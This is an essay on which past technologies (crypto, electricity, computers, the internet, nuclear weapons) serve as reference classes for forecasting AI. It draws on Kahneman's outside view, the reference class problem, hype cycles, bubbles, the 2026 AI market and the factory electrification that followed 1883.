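# Past Technologies as Reference Classes for AI

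## What a reference class is, and why AI fits many

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on comparisons with earlier technologies. Economists look at how long electricity took to raise output, security scholars at how states handled the atomic bomb, and sceptics at the promises made by cryptocurrency's backers. Each comparison puts AI in a *reference class*, a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to base a prediction on their outcomes. AI resembles many earlier technologies, but only in some respects, so people who reason carefully from history still make very different predictions.

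The use of reference classes in forecasting owes much to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and to a textbook that took much longer to write than planned.

### Kahneman's curriculum

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the curriculum. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. As he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

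He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team debated this for a few minutes, then went back to work as before. The book was finished eight years later. By then Kahneman had long since left the team and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

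Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named these two ways of thinking the *inside view* and the *outside view*. People taking the inside view forecast from the details and causes of the case at hand, which here were the outline, the finished chapters and the pace so far. People taking the outside view forecast from the record of similar cases. They use a *base rate*, the share of cases in the reference class in which the outcome occurred. Fox's base rate for failure was about 40 percent. He had known the facts behind it all along, yet the estimate he wrote down minutes earlier was as optimistic as everyone else's.

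The record helps because it reflects troubles that no planner would think to list. Divorces, illnesses and problems with the bureaucracy delayed Kahneman's team, and each was improbable beforehand. Earlier teams had run into similar kinds of trouble, so their completion times already included such delays, and a forecaster could use those times without knowing what had gone wrong. The forecaster starts with the base rate and adjusts it for what is special about the case. For example, someone guessing a New York woman's height should start with the average for women in the city and guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

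One story is weak evidence, and Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. Fox was also quoting from memory. Kahneman's more general argument, which Bent Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo also make in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), is that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both views with equal skill. They add that a method built on precedent may miss an extreme outcome without precedent. This hardly matters for railways and bridges, but it matters a good deal for AI because some forecasters expect such an outcome.

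### The reference class problem

Fox's reference class was easy to find, because the team was writing a new curriculum and other teams had done the same. Often the choice is much less clear. A puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977, shows why. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a version with these numbers:

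| Class | People at the rodeo | Number who paid | Chance that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Boy Scouts, past or present | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Alfred was at the rodeo. He is Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Did he sneak in? The chance is 99, 10 or 33 percent, depending on the class, and the percentages give no reason to prefer one class to another. The natural wish is to look up Canadian former Scouts, but Alfred is the only one. (Read strictly, the totals do settle his case: nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, one more than the ten who paid, so somebody must be both. With a dozen payers the accident disappears and the puzzle stays.)

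This is the *reference class problem*: any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which to use. John Venn observed in 1866 that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That doesn't work for Alfred, because neither the Scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that rival theories of probability face the same problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He proposed making conditional probability the basic notion. On this view, there is one probability that Alfred paid given that he was a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, and we should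 not expect to find an unconditional one as well.

Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions, such as an insurer. If two statistical models disagree about a large number of people, the modeller can use those people's outcomes to show that at least one model is wrong, and correct it. The problem remains in full for a single case like the arrival of AI, because no one can observe many such arrivals and count how many turned out like electricity.

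In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman deferred to Flyvbjerg as the expert on how to pick a reference class. He thought Flyvbjerg would probably say to try more than one class, accept the answer if they roughly agree, and "do some more thinking" if they do not. The classes that fit AI give different answers, so the extra thinking has to be about which features of an earlier technology caused its outcome and whether AI shares them. This reasoning uses the inside view again, this time to choose the class.

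### General-purpose and over-promised technologies

Two of the classes that people propose for AI need a definition. Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if people use it across most of the economy and it keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The term goes back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who suggested in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) that a few such technologies, among them the steam engine and the electric motor, drove whole eras of growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, state the three usual criteria:

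- *Pervasiveness*: the technology spreads to most sectors.
- *Improvement*: it gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
- *Innovation spawning*: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Recent reviews find that AI qualifies as a general purpose technology. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025) concludes that systems which produce text, images and code appear to meet all three criteria, and *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) concludes the same about AI as a whole. But this classification is of limited use. Most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out, so the class has no clear boundary. The class is also very small. Their examples are steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology, and a base rate drawn from four cases is not very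 reliable.

Forecasts of growth depend on which class AI is put in. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at the higher level but grew no faster than before. A dynamo, their example of a general-purpose technology, keeps growth up for longer because it leads to further inventions, and a microscope does so by making research more productive.

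A technology is *over-promised* if its backers publicly claimed it would achieve certain results by a certain date and it fell far short. Requiring a public claim and a date keeps the class from including every product that somebody found disappointing. An over-promised technology can also be general-purpose, because it can miss its backers' dates badly and still spread through the economy a generation later.

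### Three forecasts that people run together

"Will AI be like electricity?" combines at least three questions: how fast AI's capabilities will grow, how large their effects on work and output will be and how soon they will come, and how likely serious harm is. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for sorting public claims about AI, separates technical progress from adoption and from impact, and treats the expectation of benefit or harm as a further dimension. She uses self-driving cars as a cautionary example. They exist and have a better safety record than human drivers, but public distrust, regulation and gaps in infrastructure have made their large-scale rollout much slower than their promoters predicted.

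The history of computing shows the same split. For an economist in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, electricity would have been a good reference class for the economic effects of computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau date electricity's arrival in American industry to 1894 and find that productivity growth picked up only after 1915, once factories ran machines on separate motors and power grids had spread. Computers followed a similar course. Productivity growth was lower after 1971 than in the decades before, and the gains were only becoming visible when Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote in 2005.

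The same comparison would have been wrong about the pace of improvement by a factor of a hundred or more, because the price of information technology fell that much faster than the price of electricity had. Yet computers spread through American firms more slowly than electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may be one reason, since a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year does well to wait. An economist who correctly predicted the price collapse and inferred that computers would quickly take over the office would have been wrong about how fast they spread. Nobody in 1971 could have known which half of the comparison would hold.

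Questions about harm need different precedents. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for risk, to the Industrial Revolution for economic transformation, and to the progression from personal computers to mobile phones for the broad pattern of development. He adds that nuclear history is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model can spread at little cost once someone has released it.

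A comparison can still be useful for some purposes despite such differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that a mismatch can itself be instructive, for instance when it shows that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. This is a sound defence of using the analogy to find policy ideas, but not of using it to find a base rate, because a base rate applies to a new case only to the extent that the cases are alike.

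### The comparisons in circulation

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), and he does not call the list complete. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The list includes brain, alien, slave, trick, nuclear weapons and "the new electricity". Maas holds that analogies are more or less suitable for a given purpose, and that none is simply wrong. The choice still has consequences. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

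Most of the 55 could never serve as reference classes. Nobody has a record of how earlier aliens turned out. To forecast from a comparison one needs past cases, an outcome, and some way of counting how often it occurred, and few of the popular images for AI supply all of these. The serious disagreement is among five positions:

- AI belongs with crypto and other over-promised technologies, a view to which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, comes close when it describes talk of human-level AI in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) as central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment".
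- AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and people can remain in control of it without drastic measures, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).
- AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which add to a nation's power and could cause mass destruction, according to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).
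- AI differs in kind from every earlier technology because it will take over the research that improves it, a loop that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, writing in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expected to begin within two to ten years.
- No single class can carry the forecast, a position with roots in a 2010 dispute on the forum LessWrong, and one that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, pressed in 2021 by proposing, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes, that people drop the term "outside view" for something less ambiguous.

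## The case for crypto and other over-promised technologies

Critics who compare AI with crypto usually accept that AI systems are useful, but they object that companies raise money on what the systems will do later, and that investors have fallen for this kind of story before. In 2017, according to AuManufacturing, promoters promised that blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, would transform every industry. Companies added the word to their names and their share prices soared, whether or not they used the technology. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to signal its bet on the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle* lists blockchain and the metaverse among technologies that looked compelling but never reached mainstream use.

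AI start-ups went through a similar phase. Venture capitalists backed 1,028 of them in 2018, up from 291 in 2013, according to Fortune (2019), citing the data firm PitchBook. Twenty-six of the 2018 companies had "A.I." in their names, up from one in 2013.

### The argument from the sales pitch

*AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025) describes how such a story can keep money flowing for years. Companies say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a few years or even months away. Researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that can make $100 billion in profit. Each new product then counts as a sign that AGI is near. The faults of current products matter little, because AGI is supposed to be a new kind of system without them. The institute adds that promoters of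 earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem.

A company's forecast of its own success deserves less weight than the same forecast from somebody with nothing to sell, though a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling existing methods, so the answers don't address what better methods could do.

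In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2023) makes a separate argument about cost. AI systems sometimes make things up, so a radiologist who uses one should study the X-ray as carefully as before, then compare their reading with the software's and look again if the two differ. Used this way, AI makes radiology more accurate but more expensive. Vendors instead promise that each worker will do more and employers will need fewer of them. Doctorow's argument is strong wherever checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, but much weaker where checking takes little work.

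### AI's own booms and slumps

AI has disappointed its backers before, and that record is closer to the present case than crypto's. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) recounts the excitement in the 1960s about ELIZA, an early chatbot, and the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when funding and interest fell away. Between the two winters, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would get there first. The AI Now Institute calls the programme a failure even on its own terms and compares it to present efforts, because both relied on more computing power and data rather than on a scientific breakthrough.

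Promoters made another round of promises in the 2010s, predicting that by about 2020 AI would be fully capable of taking over driving and medical diagnosis. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) cited both predictions in its report on AI's failure to live up to its hype.

AI's own history therefore qualifies it as an over-promised technology, but it is less clear how much that history helps predict its future. Somebody who concluded from the first winter that AI would never amount to much would have looked right for decades and would now be badly wrong. The methods have also changed, from the leading programs of the 1980s, which applied rules that experts had written down, to current models, which learn from data. This raises the reference class problem again, because a forecaster has to decide whether to treat AI as a single technology that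 has had several booms or as a series of different ones.

### How futurists' predictions turned out

The programmer Dan Luu wanted to know which methods of long-range prediction work. To avoid choosing futurists by preference, he evaluated those on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to judge. All had poor records. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as good predictors, though he admits that choosing them from memory may have introduced bias.

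| Predictor | Share correct | Main method, in Luu's account |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Treating computers, biotechnology and "quantum" as cure-alls |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Assuming that exponential progress continues almost everywhere |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Extending existing trends |
| Steve Yegge (added) | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan (added) | 100% | Betting against other people's rash predictions |

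Other futurists made too few checkable predictions to be scored. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague, and Luu found no accurate ones among the few he could check from Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco.

Kurzweil's score is the most relevant to AI, and the most disputed. His supporters credit him with 86 percent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more that were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list that one of those supporters had cited and arrived at 7 percent. The gap shows how much the score depends on the grader, and Luu worked alone. But he also explains how particular predictions failed. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3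 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded up and then assumed that the gains would accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

Kurzweil looked at the shape of a curve and ignored what was driving it. Luu recalls that chip engineers at the time already expected the fastest gains to end, and that lecturers taught undergraduates why. Forecasts that extend a curve of AI test scores are open to the same objection, unless the forecaster can explain what will keep the scores rising. Luu's results are less damaging to forecasts by people who build AI systems, because the more accurate predictors he found, such as Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their fields deeply, though people who build AI systems also tend to have a financial stake in the outcome.

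### Whether disappointment leads to recovery

Backers of a struggling technology often argue that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this curve, a breakthrough attracts publicity and expectations peak. Projects then fail, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment". Finally, practical uses spread and the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity".

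The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in crypto, made a similar argument when it likened doubts about Bitcoin and 3D printing to a magazine's early doubts about the internet. David Gerard, a critic of crypto, observes that the hype cycle appeals to advocates of failed technologies because it makes the technologies' success look inevitable.

Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, wrote that the predictions had held up "Not that well" (*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*). Dedehayir and Steinert (*The hype cycle model*, 2016) searched Gartner's own databases for hype cycles and found mismatches with what Gartner had reported.

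The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half fell into the trough and about three in ten stayed there. These estimates are rough because excitement is hard to measure precisely. Cloud computing rose without a slump, while home 3D printers and Web3, a proposed internet built on blockchains, slumped and had not recovered.

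*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) seems to contradict this. It cites *Picking the ICT technology winners*, by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, as evidence that most of 151 technologies pass through all five stages of the hype cycle. But Kaivo-Oja and colleagues calculated rankings and other indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner places every technology on those charts somewhere along the curve, so the charts alone can't show that technologies really move along it. Gartner itself accepts in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some technologies enter the trough and never leave.

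The curve has also been a poor guide to AI so far. In June 2024, Gartner judged that generative AI had passed its peak of expectations, as reported in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) still described investment in AI as strong, though the value companies got from it was uneven.

### Bubbles in technologies that worked

A technology can work while its investors lose most of their money. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch, explains why. They took 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, drawn from economists' research on long waves of growth, and asked which had set off speculation and which had not. Many people make the mistake of studying only the bubbles. Without the other innovations for comparison, they can't tell whether a feature the bubbles share is just as common where no bubble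 formed.

They call a rise and fall in prices a bubble if many novice investors joined in and an identifiable story about the technology accompanied the boom. Four factors make one more likely:

- *Uncertainty*: nobody yet knows which companies will profit or how.
- *Pure plays*: investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on the technology.
- *Narratives*: a story brings investors' beliefs into line.
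- *Novices*: inexperienced people can easily enter the market.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then tried the framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. They offer only probabilities, and they discuss several technologies that never had a bubble even though the theory implied one was likely.

None of the four factors measures how well the technology works. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children and set off no speculation. Radio also worked, but Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

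The best evidence comes from one technology in two cities. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps in 1879, and a small circle of wealthy locals financed his company and its offshoots. The shares traded little, and no bubble formed. A London company formed to sell the same lighting system became part of a bubble in the spring of 1882. The London exchange charged lower commissions than New York's, listed small companies, and gave traders two weeks to settle, so people could buy shares they could not afford. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that the British bubble did lasting damage because it helped bring about a restrictive law, and London remained without electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it.

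Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was several times the size of the dot-com bubble relative to the economy. After the crash, the railway companies used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. In the dot-com crash, the NASDAQ fell 77 percent between March 2000 and September 2002, and after inflation it did not recover until 2018. But online sales in the United States grew from 0.9 percent of retail in 2000 to 15.4 percent in 2023, according to figures compiled by Pellon (2026) in *The Conflation Problem*.

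The online toy seller eToys shows how a promise can be partly right and still ruin investors. Early in 2000 the company was worth $7.7 billion, more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, even though Toys "R" Us took in as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys believed that traditional retailers would soon disappear. eToys closed in March 2001. Toys "R" Us also went bankrupt, in 2017, after losing its customers to Amazon and Walmart.

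Doctorow sorts bubbles by what they leave behind. He says the telecoms frauds of the 1990s left fibre-optic cable, while crypto left little. An AI crash would leave trained models, data centres and a lot of published research, although the chips would lose value much faster than buried cable does.

### The market in autumn 2026

AI shares were falling by late autumn 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political limits on data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Chip companies did worse. Their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December.

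These losses are serious but far smaller than those of 2000 to 2002. They could still spread widely, because seven companies closely tied to generative AI made up a third of the value of all listed American companies, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026).

Debt is the larger concern. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A collapse in share prices hurts shareholders first, but if the companies have borrowed heavily, their lenders can fail too, and businesses with no connection to AI may then struggle to get loans. The warning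 is about how companies pay for AI, so it would apply even if every model performed as advertised.

### Paying customers and measured abilities

The main reply to the crypto comparison is that people already pay to use AI. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted the usual story that builders of a general-purpose technology spend too much too early and revenue arrives too late. He became less confident in that story in 2026, when record spending coincided with a similar surge in revenue. He notes that the payments company Stripe had never seen a generation of companies grow revenue as fast.

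The clearest example is Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

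Fast growth does not prove that a business is sound. The head of eToys claimed that revenue was growing by 40 percent a month while the company deliberately lost money to build its brand. Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs than eToys was, but it has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and quarterly growth had already slowed from 144 to 47 percent. The filing is therefore strong evidence that AI has customers, but it does much less to show that investors will get their money back.

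The other part of the reply is that the systems have kept improving. In 2025 the economist Servaas Storm argued that language models had reached "peak GenAI", with little more to gain from scaling, and that the bubble was about to burst. The first claim now looks wrong. In the paper that introduced the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Storm's second claim was closer to right, though share prices did not fall until a year later and the fall has so far been limited.

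AI Now's objection that such tests measure only a narrow skill at answering closed questions doesn't apply to the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in October 2026, and the company described the work that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day after the models found the proof, there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Doctorow's point about the cost of checking has little force here because mathematicians, unlike radiologists, can rely on a computer checker instead of trusting the model.

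### What the comparison still predicts

The record of over-promised technologies is most useful for judging predicted dates. When a company announces that AI will take over some job by a certain year, it is safest to assume that it will take longer, unless someone who knows the job can explain how the remaining obstacles will be overcome. Economic forecasts call for the same caution. In a survey that Storm cites, about 80 percent of 6,000 firms using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Much of that period predates the current models, so the survey is better evidence about past promises than about what firms will gain next. The consultancy PwC forecast that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, a prediction that can soon be checked.

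The comparison also gives investors a reason to expect losses even if AI succeeds. *AI's double bubble trouble* reports that Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy but also thinks that many people will lose a lot of money in a bubble. Mike Lenox, a business professor at the University of Virginia, told UVA Darden that a bubble was already forming and that a shakeout of weaker companies is a normal phase for a new technology.

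Neither the comparison nor the four factors can be used to predict when overpriced shares will fall. The economist Robert Shiller warned Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, about overpriced shares in 1996. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, roughly doubled over the next three years or so and then lost nearly half its value. Even at its lowest point, it was higher than on the day of the warning.

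## The case for electricity, computers and the internet

People who compare AI with electricity accept that AI works, and most expect it to change the economy a great deal, but they disagree with AI's boosters about how long this will take. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest statement of this view in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", a label they also apply to electricity and the internet, and predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities.

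The essay makes two largely separate arguments. The economic argument is that more capable AI will not by itself overcome the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control by monitoring systems and limiting what they may do, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that a reader can accept one argument and doubt the other. The history of electricity mainly supports the economic argument, because factory motors could not make plans of their own and so posed no alignment problem.

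### Four stages from capability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor see a long chain of events between a more capable model and any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people can shape them at several points along the way. In slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
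|---|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Products are less reliable than demonstrations suggest |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

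The gap between capabilities and products is easy to underestimate. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and lawyers spend their days on other things. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Both examples come from the original essay, as reported in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft.

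Slow adoption also holds back the earlier stages, because developers learn from real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving produces better data, but this happened on public roads and took more than two decades. Much of the information AI would need about a workplace is a trade secret or was never written down. When new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, societies limit how fast those experiments can go.

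Users then have to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Institutions adapt even more slowly and less predictably. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

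Radiology shows how much a technology's effects can differ from what its capabilities suggest. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Ten years later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the rise to any skill at which radiologists beat AI. Radiology is only one profession, and people cite it so often because Hinton's prediction failed so visibly.

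### How factories took up electricity

The standard precedent for the last stage, adaptation, is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. They called this the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics (quoted in IMF 2025). David argued that electricity had at first seemed to do just as little for productivity.

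In most factories before electricity, as Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work could stop in a whole room.

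Factory owners probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Later, many factories used several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. The big change was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and factories no longer needed the shafts.

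Once electric motors replaced heavy overhead shafting, factory owners could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them. They could also build on one storey with lighter walls, and alter one department without shutting down the others (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

The table below shows how long the gains took to arrive. The figures are Devine's, but the electric shares for 1899 and 1919 are taken from *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), which cites his work.

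| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | just under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity's share rose by 50 percentage points while output per hour rose by 28 percent. In the next ten years, the share rose by 23 points, but output per hour rose by 72 percent. The timing suggests that installing motors brought modest gains, and that large gains came once owners built factories around the motors. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause.

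Factory owners had good reasons to wait to electrify. David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Power from utilities was also expensive until about the First World War, when large central stations and regional networks brought the price down. Before that could happen, utilities had to escape regulation by town governments.

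Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans immigrated to the United States each year. The war and then new laws stopped this, and after 1920 industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer. David and Wright argue that the 1920s were exceptional because these changes coincided with electrification. German factories electrified at a similar rate, but Germany still lagged behind the United States in productivity, which Ding and Dafoe attribute to inefficient use of the new systems.

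The forty-year delay is therefore a poor guide to the delay for AI. It depended on how long buildings lasted, what power cost and who could enter the country. A firm that wants to use AI rarely has to replace its building, and it can have a new model on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one source of delay but think it has made diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use, only slightly faster. Learning to use the technology and reorganising work around it still take time.

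The internet is a more recent precedent for the same pattern. Narayanan notes in his slides that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the start. Yet the effect on productivity was small. The change took a few decades and devastated a few professions, but most workers kept their jobs and did them with new tools. He expects most knowledge work to pass through generative AI in the same way.

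### Reference class or causal theory

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected many readers' interpretation of the essay, which was that it put AI in a class with electricity and predicted its effects from that comparison. They said the core of their thesis is a causal account of how capabilities turn into effects, and that it doesn't depend on sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a sudden breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

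On this account, the thesis is a causal theory, and history is evidence for the causes. This is better than a bare reference class because the delays after steam, electricity and computers are few and had partly different causes. Steam, for example, was slow to raise productivity partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, according to the IMF. With a causal theory, we can identify which causes still apply. The theory also implies that delays should be short wherever nobody needs to reorganise anything.

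But a theory that fits both fast and slow progress in capabilities is harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. The thesis may also allow for more change than the word "normal" suggests. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that they may expect something close to human-level AI to arrive gradually over a few decades and replace much human labour. If so, the change would be greater than even the Industrial Revolution.

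Large gains at firms that had changed little about how they work would still count against the theory. *Lab vs. Life* suggests this could happen because a flexible enough AI might adapt to a job as it stands, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to redesign the job. Rapid adoption by start-ups or loosely regulated countries would also count against the theory if more careful rivals then had to follow or fail. Finally, the theory assumes that caution slows adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. Scott Alexander disputes this in his reply for the AI Futures Project, citing an untested update to the chatbot Grok.

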